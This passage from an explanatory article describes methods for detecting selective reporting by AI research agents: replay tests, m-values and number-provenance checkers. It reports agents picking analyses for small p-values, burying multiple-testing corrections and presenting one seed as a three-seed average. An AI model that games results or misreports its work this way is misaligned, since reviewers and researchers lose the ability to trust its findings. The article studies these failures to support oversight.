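Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03, and replay shows that it selects the analysis on 24% of favourable subsamples and 9.6% of unfavourable ones. With no real effect, 3% of datasets would be favourable, so the overall selection rate is 0.03 × 24% + 0.97 × 9.6%, or about 10%. The multiplier λ is therefore 24/10 = 2.4, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.4 = 0.072, which is no longer significant. The p-value would stay at 0.03 if the two selection rates were equal (λ = 1), and would rise to 1 if the agent selected the analysis only on favourable data.

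The correction brought the rate of false successes close to the intended 5%. For GPT-6-Luna in the simulated trial, the rate fell from 98% to 5.1%. Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published studies, shuffling the treatment or inventing one so that it could have no effect, and the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. Part of this improvement arises because the method, by convention, treats a result as not significant if no replay chooses the original analysis again. This happened for 19 of the 99 simulated datasets, even with 640 replays.

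The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance found the effect 79% of the time, but the replay test found an effect only about half the time. Replay is therefore most useful when a run has no adequate outcome record, but it does not justify failing to keep one.

### What replay assumes and costs

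The correction is valid only if the original p-value would have been valid for an analysis fixed in advance. The data must consist of independent units, such as patients or firms, which rules out most time series. The agent must describe its analysis accurately, because the method uses those descriptions to decide whether a replay matches the original. The prompt also can't depend on the data. If a supervisor rewrote it after each disappointing result, replaying the final version would not account for the supervisor's part in selecting the result.

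Two other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The agent has to choose the same analysis often enough for the reviewer to count the repeats, and with a prompt such as "find me something interesting" it may rarely repeat one. Selection also has to be at least as strong on the subsamples as on the full dataset. A weak pattern that influenced the agent's original choice may not show up in a smaller sample, and the estimated multiplier would then be too low, however many replays the reviewer runs.

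Replay takes a lot of computation because the agent has to redo the whole analysis each time. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running the final code. Gunsilius and colleagues used 1,000 replays for one published dataset and 3,000 for another. They used a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between favourable and unfavourable subsamples, which cut the number needed for a given precision by a factor of three to five. A reviewer also needs the same model and software, but the provider may have withdrawn the model.

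A reviewer could use a simpler replay to answer the third of the agent's own checks, whether it would have proposed the change if the original outcome had succeeded. In the refusal study, the reviewer would reset 50 copies of the agent to just before it saw the scores, then show half of them a 1.1-point fall in the overall refusal rate and the other half a 3.5-point fall. The medical result would be the same for all 50. If 20 of the 25 copies shown the smaller fall made medicine the main result, but only one of the 25 shown the larger fall did, the failure of the original outcome probably prompted the switch. This test is a suggestion, and it wouldn't give a corrected p-value, but it would take much less compute than a thousand replays.

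### Replay on published data

For their first published dataset, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey answers from 46 countries. The prompt, written as if by a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, asked for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. The agent, the same one that claimed to be doing a breadth check, reported that people in countries with more immigrants showed less support for government responsibility for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). It chose this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, giving a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of about 0.030.

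The result therefore remained significant even though the agent had selected it partly for its p-value. One reason for caution is that the theory assumes subsamples are a small fraction of the data, but each subsample contained 16 of the 46 countries.

The second dataset comes from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania. Asked for the most statistically compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna reported that the rise had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favourable replays and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. Multiplying the p-value by 1.72 gives a corrected value of 0.043. But the corrected value is uncertain because the number of replays was limited, and its upper bound of 0.052 is just too high for the replay test to count the result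 as significant.

On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1. It refused to lead with the smallest p-value, although it had looked at about 30 results. But it reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so a reviewer can't assume that an agent that behaved well on one task will behave well on the next.

### Why agents' own corrections fell short

Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests without being asked. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and applied a standard correction that multiplied its p-value by 26, from 0.027 to 0.70. Replay gave a p-value of 0.053.

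Such a correction is valid if the list of tests was fixed in advance and includes every analysis the agent might have reported. Agents count only the tests they ran, and which tests they run depends on the data. On subsamples of the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194. A valid list would have needed to include at least the 129 different analyses that appeared across the replays. The agent's list was shorter than that but still long enough to eliminate the finding, since correcting for just 38 analyses would have raised the p-value to 1.

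The agents also applied their corrections unevenly. In the simulated trials, three of the four corrected nearly all their significant findings, while GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. No agent returned the corrected value as the p-value of its main finding, and the agents included it in the opening of the report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings. A reviewer who sees a correction should check which tests the agent counted and whether the corrected value appears in the abstract.

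### How unusual the reported result is

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, vary the analysis while keeping the data fixed, unlike replay, which varies the data under a fixed prompt. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer, followed by a request to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then fitted 100 models and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs reported different, often opposite, results. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

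A different AI model reviewed the 160 reported analyses and passed 137 (86%) as free of major methodological errors. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 and passed 31 by majority vote. These pass rates need some qualification, because another agent had already repaired faulty statistical methods and the human reviewers often disagreed. The reviewers saw only a summary of each reported analysis, with no information about the other 99 models. In the logs, the gap was close to zero in the first ten models, grew as the agents explored, and grew further when they chose what to report.

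The m-value measures how unusual a reported result is among defensible analyses of the same data. To estimate it, Miao and colleagues use what they call the agentic bootstrap. They run many agents with opposing or neutral beliefs, log every model, and keep those that pass review. If t is the reported result, then:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ t) and (share with results ≥ t)

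For example, if 12 of 1,000 analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, m would be 2 × 0.012 = 0.024. A low m-value means that other analyses of the same data would rarely produce such a result, whereas a low p-value means that chance would rarely produce it with the reported analysis.

For the immigration question, the researchers collected 4,392 analyses from 60 runs. They calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams, and 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the 5% or so expected if the teams' results had been typical of the agents' analyses. The 60 runs cost about $100, or $1.68 each. At that price, 1,000 replays would cost roughly $1,700, though the price would vary with the model and the task.

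A result can have an ordinary m-value even if the agent selected it for its p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for their own immigration finding, since about 12% of the 811 comparison analyses were at least as negative. Yet the agent had been 2.4 times as likely to select that analysis when it looked favourable. An unusual result can also be correct if most of the other analyses share a flaw.

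The m-value also depends on which agents supply the comparison. Adding agents with more extreme beliefs can make an unusual result look typical. However, when Miao and colleagues rebuilt their comparison set with a different model, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. Giving agents beliefs may also no longer produce much variety. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

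### Tracing numbers to their source

Software can do part of the fifth step, tracing a number to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. They checked 256 numbers from 18 of the agents' papers against the agents' files. Of the 53 numbers that lacked proper support, 47 were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. After weighting to represent all the numbers in those papers, that share was 81%.

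One paper credited its proposed method with a score that belonged to the baseline. Another presented the result from a single random seed as the average of three. A third reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but that value appeared only in the log as a step's duration in seconds. The overhead figure is plainly a mistake. Presenting one seed as an average changes the definition of an outcome while keeping its name, like some of the switches described at the start, and a reader can't tell from the files alone whether the agent did it deliberately.

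Searching the result files for a reported number is a poor test, because a real number from the wrong experiment will pass. In these samples, a simple search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on matching values in the files. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 instead of 0.4583. It certifies the original only if the labels fit well enough and none of the ten altered numbers fits as well. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry with the corresponding label, so the checker certified it. In another, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

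Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) came from the right source. But it certified only 23% of the numbers in the papers reserved for the final test. Among the numbers it did not certify, 57% in those papers and 72% in the papers used for development also had the right source, so treating "not verified" as "false" would reject more sound numbers than unsupported ones. The checker can miss a correctly sourced number because a sentence contains several numbers, a file has vague labels, or a neighbouring value fits equally well.

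A person should check the numbers the checker leaves unresolved, and a language model can help decide which to check first. A language model given the same evidence as the human labellers recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among numbers the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted came from the right source.

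Neither method is designed to detect outcome switching. In the refusal study, the checker would probably certify the 4.2, because the agent's files contain that value with a label for medical prompts. Only a comparison with the outcome record would show that the study was meant to report a different outcome.

### What each method misses

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the record, report, code and logs | A specific record and complete logs | Choices that a vague record left open |
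| Replay | The same model and often hundreds of replays | A poor measure that the agent would choose whatever the results |
| m-value | A varied set of defensible analyses | Selection of a result that happens to be typical |
| Provenance checker | Result files with clear labels | An accurate number for the wrong outcome, or a flawed experiment |

All four can also miss selection among runs. If ten independent runs test a training change that has no effect, the chance that at least one produces a 95% interval entirely above zero is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%. A supervisor could submit only that run, with a proper outcome record, complete logs and correctly sourced numbers, and replay might find that the agent had selected nothing. The reviewer should ask for a list of every run and check it against the evaluation program's log or the bill for computing time.
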